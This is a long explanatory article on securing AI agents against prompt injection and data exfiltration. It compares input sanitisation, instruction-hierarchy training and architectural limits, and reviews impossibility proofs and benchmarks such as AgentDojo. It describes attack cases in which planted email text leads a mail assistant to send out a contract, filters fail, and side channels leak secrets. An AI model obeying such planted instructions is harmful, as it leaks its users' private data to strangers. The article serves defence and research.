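# Can input sanitisation and model alignment secure AI agents against data exfiltration?

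## How an agent can be made to leak data, and three ways to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. Companies give agents these tools because much office work consists of reading something in one place and acting on it in another. But anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try to steer it. If the agent also holds private data and can send messages, the attempt may end in data exfiltration, meaning that private data reaches someone who has no right to it. Developers defend against this by cleaning what the agent reads, training the model to ignore instructions planted there, and using ordinary software to restrict what the agent can reach and where it can send things. Security engineers and AI companies disagree about how much protection the cleaning and training can give without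 the restrictions.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context window holds everything it can use at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, the model's own reasoning, and whatever the tools have returned. All of this reaches the model as a single stream, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Markers divide the stream into roles, and developers intend each role to carry a different amount of authority. For example, the agent is supposed to use a web page under the "tool" marker as information, not obey instructions in it. But the markers are part of the same stream, and no separate mechanism enforces them. The model gives them weight only because it learned to do so in training.

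To send an email, a model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in its fields (recipient, subject, body). The surrounding program carries out the request with whatever credentials the developer has supplied and puts the result back into the context window, where the model continues from it. This cycle repeats until the task is finished, and each turn can bring in new text, some of it written by strangers. Conventional code can inspect each request and refuse it before the program carries it out.

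### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated the attack early on against real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, and listed data theft among the consequences. The attacker needed no access to the system and only had to leave text where the system was likely to retrieve it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack in terms of authority, as planted text that influences the agent's behaviour although its source has no legitimate standing to direct the agent.

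In indirect injection the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer forbids. This matters for defence because a model can refuse many jailbreaks on the content of the request, such as help with a weapon, which is objectionable whoever asks for it. But "Forward the contract to this address" may be worded identically whether it is a legitimate request from the user or a stranger's attempt at theft.

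The blogger and programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the analogy is dangerous. Databases treat commands and data as different kinds of thing, so programmers could fix SQL injection at its root with queries that never run user input as a command. A language model, however, only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged party can talk into misusing its powers, and argues that developers should plan for a risk they can reduce but perhaps never remove. Researchers have tried to formalise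 this argument, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

### The lethal trifecta and a mail assistant

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), a successful injection can leak data only if three conditions hold: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot instruct the agent, and without an outward channel the data cannot leave.

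These conditions are easy to meet. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send email to it. An agent can send data out through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. Breaking up the trifecta prevents leaks but not other attacks. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated attacker got the agent running an office vending machine to cut prices and cancel another customer's order, neither of which required leaking data.

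Suppose a manager asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages and deal with the routine ones. The assistant can read the mailbox, open a folder that holds an unsigned contract, and send mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the contract to an outside address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks with two terms from software security. The attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the stranger's message and the sink is the send function. Lecture slides from UT Austin place the trust boundary between the source and the sink, in the context window, where trusted instructions and untrusted data mix.

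| What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| The mail program copies the stranger's message into the context window | Input sanitisation: a filter withholds the message, strips the planted instruction or marks the text as data |
| The model writes a request to open the contract | Model alignment: the model disregards the instruction and goes on summarising. Access limit: software refuses to open the folder during this task |
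| The contract's text enters the context window, and the model writes an email containing it | Model alignment: the model declines to pass the contract on |
| The mail program sends the email | Limit on the outward channel: software refuses the address or holds the message until the manager approves it |

The assistant leaks the data without anyone breaking into anything. It uses its own valid credentials, and each action is one it might properly take in another context.

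### What each protection acts on

Input sanitisation acts on the text before the model uses it. The simplest version blocks known suspicious phrases, but David C advises against relying on this because an attacker can keep rephrasing. David C does say that marking outside content as data makes injection harder. A more elaborate version puts a classifier between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI reports that such classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, which have come to resemble ordinary business correspondence with a false pretext. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. OpenAI argues that spotting this kind of attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. In the mail example, the filter would have to know whether the manager had agreed to share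 the contract.

Model alignment, in the narrow sense relevant here, trains the model to decide which instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank instructions by origin, with the system's first, then the developer's, then the user's, and last any found in a tool's output. The training presents conflicting instructions of different ranks and rewards the model for following the higher-ranking one. The protection also applies in situations that no filter designer foresaw, but it fails whenever the model mistakes one origin for another.

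Architectural limits restrict what an agent can access and where its actions can send data. In an example from an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a purchasing agent's model proposes approving a $1.2 million invoice, and a short program blocks the payment because it exceeds a $50,000 limit. The program does not check whether someone deceived the model. It does need the request in structured form, because only another language model could interpret a free-form sentence. Code can check an email's recipient against an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations, but it is much harder to write a rule that determines whether the body reveals confidential information.

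On access, David C relays the principle that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The stranger has no right to open the contract, so an assistant with the stranger's message in its context shouldn't be able to open it either. Such limits depend on accurate lists and settings. O'Reilly recounts a case in which researchers paid about five dollars for an expired domain that was still on a vendor's allow-list.

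Some products contain controls that fall between these kinds. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks whether ChatGPT would send information from a conversation to a third party and, if so, asks the user or blocks the transfer. Other systems have a second language model judge whether an action looks dangerous. That check is applied at the outward channel, but an attacker may be able to deceive the second model too, which is why O'Reilly insists on plain code. Controls should be judged by whether they still work once the agent's model has been completely fooled.

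### Good values and knowing who is speaking

"Alignment" more often means giving a model good aims, but good aims do not determine whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of everyone in a conversation but to take direction only from its principals: Anthropic, the business deploying the model, and the user. Claude should treat search results, documents and tool outputs as information, not as instructions to follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, then decide what to do based on what its principals want.

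A model with good values can still carry out a stranger's orders if it mistakes them for text from a trusted source, much as a conscientious secretary can send a contract to a thief who has forged the director's signature. Ye and colleagues studied this confusion by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages placed under different role markers, so that the probes would not learn style. When they then put text written like a user's under the tool marker, the probes for three of the models still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of belonging to the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but when they rewrote one type of attack to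 keep its argument and remove its imitation of a trusted role, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Newer models may separate roles better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Yet it did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the report. These results also suggest that a company learns little about whether its mail assistant will leak a contract from how often the model refuses harmful requests.

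### Two meanings of "secure"

Arguments about agent security often confuse two standards. Under the first, a system is secure if no attack of a stated class can succeed. An example is the claim that no text in any message can cause mail to be sent to an address outside a given list. This claim covers wordings that nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover attacks outside the class, and it is true only if the code and the list are correct. Under the second standard, a system is secure if attacks succeed rarely enough for what is at stake. Evidence for this comes from trying attacks and counting how many succeed, so it depends on how good the attackers were.

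OpenAI has mostly argued in statistical terms. Fortune (2025) quoted it as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI called deterministic guarantees "challenging" and hopes users will come to trust an agent as they would a security-aware colleague. The Decoder considered the comparison with scams misleading. One reason to be cautious about it is that copies of a model share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one user's agent may work on many others.

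A low attack success rate can also mislead when attackers can easily try many times. Anthropic has written that a 1% success rate against its own browser agent is still "meaningful risk". If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing, while revising it in response to the agent's behaviour may succeed much more often than the formula suggests. Willison writes that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade. David C concludes that where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model at all. A 1% rate might be acceptable for an assistant that books restaurants but not for one that can open merger documents.

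### The two positions

Hardly anyone proposes using only one kind of protection. *Understanding prompt injections* describes how OpenAI combines training with link checks, isolated environments and user confirmations, and O'Reilly's article says that nobody should abandon filtering or training. The disagreement is over which layer an organisation can rely on when it decides which systems to connect.

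The case for relying on filters and training is that falling for an injection is a failure of judgement, and models' judgement is improving. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a range of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks, then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The attacker's success rate has fallen with each release, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are delivered through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives higher average attack success rates, between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models, in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the kind that threatens a mail assistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5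 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a stronger result reported by Anthropic, in which attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with two safeguards switched on, and in 3.7% without them. One safeguard scans inputs and the other blocks dangerous actions, so the zero does not measure filtering and training alone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Still, attack success rates are falling steeply, and a model that understands context can handle requests that no rule anticipated. For example, the manager can ask it to write to a new client without first editing a list. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, and companies already trust human employees with contracts.

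Advocates of architectural defences argue that an attacker can phrase a deception in endless ways, but an agent can take only a limited number of actions, and the defender decides which to allow. O'Reilly likewise locates the breach in the agent's action rather than in the injection. A check in ordinary code gives the same answer however persuasive the stranger's message was, even if the attacker is more capable than any in the tests. The GPT-Red results show why this matters. Human attackers had beaten GPT-5.1 in 13% of a set of scenarios, and the automated attacker beat it in 84% of the same set. A judgement of that model's safety based on the human results would have been badly wrong within a few months. The drawback of the architectural approach is that somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may do. This is manageable for an agent that only approves invoices, but much harder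 for a general assistant that may summarise a file, run code and query company records in the same session. Under a strict rule, the mail assistant could not answer a first-time correspondent unless the manager approved the reply.

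## What theory says about filters, training and data-flow limits

Tests show how an agent handles the attacks that testers tried, but they can't show whether a filter or a trained model could ever stop all attacks. Several research groups have published proofs that bear on that question. Most of the proofs establish less than their papers' titles suggest, and some concern jailbreaks, not planted instructions.

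### One channel for instructions and data

SQL injection worked because programmers pasted a visitor's input into the text of a database command, and the database had to work out from the finished text which parts were command. A parametrised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank where the input will go. The database settles the command's structure before the input fills the blank, so it can store or compare the input but never run it, whatever the input contains.

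David C argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent, because they never fix the structure of their instructions before seeing the data. On this view, filters, training and markers are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

Trusted and untrusted text mix in the arithmetic inside a model. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes each next step from a weighted sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into a trusted part and an untrusted part. When the mail assistant writes its next word, the sum includes the stranger's message. A developer could force the stranger's share to zero, but then the assistant couldn't summarise the message. The same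 sum also determines whether the next word belongs to a summary or a tool call.

Putting instructions and data in a shared channel makes attacks possible, but it doesn't prove that they must succeed. A clerk who reads both the director's orders and strangers' letters can usually keep them apart. But with a shared channel, developers lose the kind of assurance that parametrised queries gave them against SQL injection. Willison complained in 2022 that no number of automated tests could make a developer certain that nobody would find a wording that got through.

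### Giving data its own representation

One reply is to build models that receive instructions and data in different forms. A model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether the manager or the stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The surrounding software assigns the roles according to where the text came from, so a stranger cannot type anything that would give their text the embeddings of instructions.

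Fine-tuning models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way used ordinary instruction data and no examples of attacks. It reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Both tests used single exchanges with small models, a much simpler setting than an agent working through a mailbox.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they think necessary. Attacks on it still succeed because the rotation only guarantees that the model receives a correct mark. The model has to learn how to respond to that mark, and may do so imperfectly. A database has no way to execute what fills the blank, so its protection doesn't depend on learning. A larger model trained this way on real attacks might do much better, but it would still have to handle data that it ought to act on.

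### When the same sentence is an order and an attack

An assistant may need to treat identically worded emails differently, depending on what its user asked for and who wrote the email. Suppose a manager tells the assistant, "Do what Priya asks in her email about the contract," and Priya's email asks for the contract to be sent to the other side's lawyers. The assistant should follow that instruction, even though it comes from outside content. If the manager had asked only for a summary, the assistant should report the request without acting on it. If a stranger wrote the email in Priya's name, following it would leak the contract.

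*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the parties may pass it on. A filter that reads only the email lacks most of this information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email the sender claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, and in the other the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. They tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, could tell the emails apart. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

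Meta trained Prompt Guard on cruder attacks. A better classifier could probably be trained to detect claims of authority, but it still couldn't verify them. Showing a model the user's request isn't enough either. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with a tool for sending email, replied to about half of the messages when the user had asked only for something like a summary, with or without the false claim.

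Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a theorem about two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information. In one, the department head has approved a travel refund, and in the other an attacker has invented the approval. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it pays with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine claim with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

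The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every deployment has one. A call to the department head or a cryptographic signature would let the agent tell the two situations apart. The theorem also does not establish how often each situation arises. If 999 of every 1,000 such claims are genuine, an agent that always pays is wrong once in a thousand times, at least until attackers notice that it always pays.

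The theorem applies to rules in ordinary code as much as to filters and trained models, because it concerns information. A rule that refuses every refund requested by email stops the fraudulent claims but also refuses all the genuine ones. Software outside the model can do better only if it has information the model lacks, such as a record of what the department head approved.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

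The best-known proof about training, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), concerns jailbreaks. It treats a trained model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Training gives the ill-behaved source a small weight, α. Text in the prompt that is typical of this source raises its weight, because it is evidence that this source is writing. If each further sentence favours the ill-behaved source by some minimum factor on average, its odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so a long enough prompt can make it dominate whenever α is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds would then be even after 14 sentences, and making α a thousand times smaller would raise that number only to 21.

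All of this assumes that the blend describes real models well, that the two sources remain distinguishable, and that the prompt can be long enough. The argument would not apply if training removed the ill-behaved source altogether. The framework also fits injection badly, because Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 to +1 for how good the behaviour is, regardless of who asked for it. Whether "I have sent the contract" is good or bad depends on who gave the order. Someone might extend the mathematics by scoring whether a model obeyed an outsider, but Wolf and colleagues have not done so.

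In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that judge text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore cannot always tell whether a program is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite.

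Their other proof does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter blocks some of a model's possible outputs and allows others, and a code turns a blocked text into an allowed one. If the model can apply the code and the recipient can reverse it, the allowed text delivers the blocked content, so a filter that judges by meaning must block it too. The same is true of every allowed text, so the filter must block everything or allow everything, unless it can determine which codes the recipient can reverse.

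Glukhov and colleagues considered a malicious user, and they say this proof does not extend to input filters. It is still relevant to data exfiltration, because the attacker receives the data and may also control how the agent changes it before sending it. A scanner that checks outgoing mail for passages from the contract cannot reliably recognise them once the agent has changed them. An allow-list avoids this problem because it checks only where a message is going. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring.

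Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient input filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and reads the request, while a much faster filter cannot even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle. Ball and colleagues built these models for the proof and concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived. They also assume that the filter is much weaker than the model, which is realistic because an equally powerful filter would cost as much to run and would itself need aligning. They write about harmful requests from users, but the same gap in computing power could in principle hide a planted instruction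 from a mail filter. They conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, which favours training over filtering but does not count against a rule that refuses an address without reading the message.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model can at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Suppose prompts lie along a line, with risk rising from left to right, and only those to the left of a threshold are safe. The wrapper leaves all of those unchanged. Because it makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. This alone is a failure at one borderline point. For a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts to get through, risk must also rise steeply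 enough near the threshold.

The theorem doesn't cover a mail filter that either delivers or quarantines each message, because its decision can change abruptly between two nearly identical messages. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review. Despite the paper's title, they define safety as a risk score for the prompt that doesn't account for who wrote each part.

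To resist injection, Pant and colleagues require that a model's decisions about refusals and tool use stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning. They argue that trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal representations, so even an ideal detector must sometimes confuse them. Its error rate is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *d* were 0.98, the detector would be wrong 1% of the time. Untrusted text also feeds into the model's decisions, and training can cover only finitely many of the ways to encode a message. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside the shared channel can guarantee the property they require.

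The step about training is the weakest. Correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour elsewhere, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will go wrong. The claim of overlap is also only partly established. Single words certainly overlap, because both sides use "send", but Pant and colleagues assume that words in context do too. They support this with measurements on a small Llama model, using a statistic that can be low even when two distributions have no point in common.

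The required property is also a poor proxy for resistance to injection, because an assistant that sent the contract to every stranger who asked, however they phrased the request, would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues do establish that training on examples cannot certify a model against every wording. They exclude systems in which software outside the model authorises tool calls.

### Schneier's and OpenAI's verdicts

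The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in July, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. An anonymous reader objected that the paper Schneier linked was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures seemed possible.

The objection is a good one, because a proof about jailbreaks applies to injection only with further premises, such as that an attacker who controls one message in a crowded context window has as much influence as a user who writes the whole prompt. Schneier had been less sure half a year earlier. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay, he and Raghavan called the problem unsolvable and said that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. But they also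 wrote "We honestly don't know" about whether anyone could build an immune model that takes trusted commands and untrusted inputs through one channel. They partly blamed training choices, such as designing models to answer when they should admit ignorance.

The January essay's admission of ignorance fits the evidence better than the July sentence. Nobody has proved that every model that receives instructions and data through the same channel must follow some planted instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did prove that an agent cannot act correctly in two situations that require different actions if it cannot tell them apart. This is in a sense a general impossibility result, but better verification reduces the number of such situations.

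In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about its browser agent, OpenAI says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. This is a forecast based on an analogy with scams, not a proof. OpenAI still expects to keep lowering the risk, and it advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid telling it to take "whatever action is needed" on their email. Logging out and confirming limit what the agent can access and do, so even OpenAI's advice doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone. Narrower requests help because they leave less doubt about what the user authorised.

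### Repeated attempts

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The calculation for 100 attempts on a browser agent uses this formula. If *p* were 2%, for example, an attacker who made fifteen attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

The answer changes a great deal if the attempts are not independent. Suppose 2% of assistants always fall for a certain attack because of how their owners configured them, and the rest never do. The first attempt still succeeds 2% of the time, but repeating it fourteen times against the same assistant doesn't raise the chance of success. Suppose instead that the attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises by two percentage points per attempt, from 2% on the first to 30% on the fifteenth. The chance of at least one success is then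 93%.

Real results can also differ from the formula. Schneier quotes a test in which single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. For fifteen attempts, the formula predicts a 38% success rate, but the reported rate was 20.0%. This is probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, and averaging over easy and hard scenarios gives a lower rate than the formula does.

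A long run of failed attacks is hard to interpret for the same reason. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that leaked nothing in 6,000 attempts. The true success rate would probably be below 0.05% if those attempts were a random sample of everything attackers might try, but they were not, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might still get through. However, David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so a company that watches for failed tool calls may catch them early.

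### Noninterference

Limits on data flow can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on counting attacks. This guarantee, called noninterference, is that what an outsider sees does not change when the secret inputs change. If O(*s*, *x*) is everything the outsider sees when the secret is *s* and all other inputs are *x*, noninterference requires that O(*s*, *x*) = O(*s′*, *x*) for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*. For example, if replacing the contract with a page of nonsense would change nothing that leaves the mail system, then nothing that leaves can reveal the contract. Language models choose words partly at random, so an agent's output probabilities have to match, rather than the outputs of individual runs.

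Software can enforce this through information-flow control, in which every piece of data carries a label, here just "secret" or "public". Anything computed from secret data is also labelled secret, and so is anything that depends on a decision made using secret data. For example, if a program looks at the contract to decide whether to send a greeting, the greeting is secret even if its text contains nothing from the contract. The software then blocks anything secret from being sent to an outsider.

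These rules are enough because an outsider sees the same thing in any two runs of the system that differ only in what the contract says. The public data in the two runs match at the start. A public result can come only from public data, so the public data still match after every step, and only public data can leave the system. This holds however the language model behaves, because everything it writes counts as secret once the contract is in its context window, whether or not a stranger has manipulated it.

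The drawback is that the assistant, having read the contract, cannot write to anyone outside, even the manager's own lawyers. A usable system needs exceptions, such as letting a message through when the manager approves it. The guarantee then depends on those exceptions being decided correctly. If a hurried manager approves a forged request, the contract goes to the thief even if every label is correct.

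The counterpart of noninterference for untrusted input is that sensitive actions must not change when a stranger's text changes. Willison quotes a similar rule from a paper on design patterns for agents, which says that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Such a rule would stop even attacks that leak nothing, like the price cuts at the vending machine, but it would also stop the assistant from acting on Priya's genuine request.

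The proof holds only if the labels and the policy are correct. If someone pastes a clause of the contract into a chat labelled public, the system can send that clause to outsiders. If the policy treats an outsider's address as internal, the software will deliver secrets there. The software must also check every route out, and the proof covers only the outputs that the designers included. A side channel is a route they left out, such as the time a reply takes or the wording of an error message.

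An allow-list restricts where an agent's requests can go, but it does not provide noninterference on its own, because a secret can still influence which permitted requests the agent makes. Suppose an agent that has read the contract may open any of 1,024 approved web pages, and an attacker can see which one it opens. This side channel can convey ten bits per visit (1,024 = 2¹⁰), so enough visits could reveal the price in the contract.

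## Experiments on filtering what the agent reads

A company can add a filter without rebuilding its agent. Filtering out an attack early helps because planted text that reaches the context window stays there, and the model processes it again at every later step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an unprotected agent. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks planted in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for the second result and 6% for the third.

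### Cleaning and marking outside text

The simplest sanitisation removes what a human reader would never see. Web pages and emails can contain comments in their code, white text on a white background, and characters that take up no space. Before the model receives a page, a program can extract the visible text, delete unusual characters and reject files that break the rules of their format. This can remove instructions hidden in these ways, but an instruction in a plain, visible sentence still gets through.

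A stricter program passes on only certain kinds of information. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes converting free text from outsiders into a closed format, which leaves an attacker little room to persuade the agent. In travel-planning tests, the attack success rate fell from 55% to 3% with GPT-5 and from 33% to 2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the ratings of GPT-5's travel plans rose slightly. The method suits prices, dates and flight numbers, but it would suit the mail assistant less well because a letter about a contract can't be reduced to a list of permitted values.

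Other methods leave the text in place and mark it as data. Microsoft's version is called spotlighting, and Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms of it:

- *Delimiting* puts special symbols before and after the outside text, and the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything between them.
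- *Datamarking* replaces every space in the outside text with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole passage.
- *Encoding* rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read without a separate decoding step.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could type them into the planted text.

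Marking may not work by teaching the model where text came from. Google's variant inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, which makes the model less likely to react to them. Google's researchers therefore expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

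### Detecting an attack

A trained classifier scores each piece of text by how closely it resembles an attack. Developers usually start from a small BERT-type model, which reads text but does not write it, and train it on harmless prompts and known attacks. If the score exceeds a threshold, software withholds the text, stops the agent or requests a slower check. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

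A second language model can do the same job with more understanding of context. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general-purpose model to find the planted instruction so that software can delete it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a "Sanitizer" that cleans every tool result before the agent reads it. The Sanitizer also receives the user's request, so it can judge whether a sentence belongs to the task. Such a check takes about a second per item.

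Some detectors rely on a test the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside content probably prompted them, not the user. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

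### How probes work

Ye and colleagues used probes to study role confusion. Researchers can also use them to look for signs of an attack inside the agent's own model. As a model processes its context, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states just before the agent began each reply. They labelled each recording by whether the latest tool result contained an attack, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

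The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving *z* = **w**·**h** + *b*. It then converts *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until this probability is high for the recordings with attacks and low for the others. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the hidden state. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add its own probe.

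Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight open models. The probes achieved an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on applications, attacks and developer instructions the probes had not been trained on. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen recording with an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Some of the models often obeyed the attacks even though their hidden states contained a clear signal of them.

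The researchers then had software insert a short passage about the risk of injection at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult tests, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Inserting the passage every time also stopped the attacks, but the model completed only 82.4% of ordinary tasks.

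High AUROC scores can be misleading because, in the usual test data, attacks appear at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model or the words, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then tested ordinary probes at the same point in the same task with the attack removed, and the probes still raised an alarm in a median of 80% of cases. The rate was 98% for harmless notices formatted like attacks.

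Adding such cases to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%. The improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in applications seen in training. In new applications it caught 82%, about the same as an ordinary probe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes a related problem, where probes learn to recognise the dataset a text came from and do much worse on data from elsewhere. Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products, where it can train them on its own traffic.

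### AgentDojo and the results of static tests

Researchers test most of these filters on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications built around an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings in the current version.

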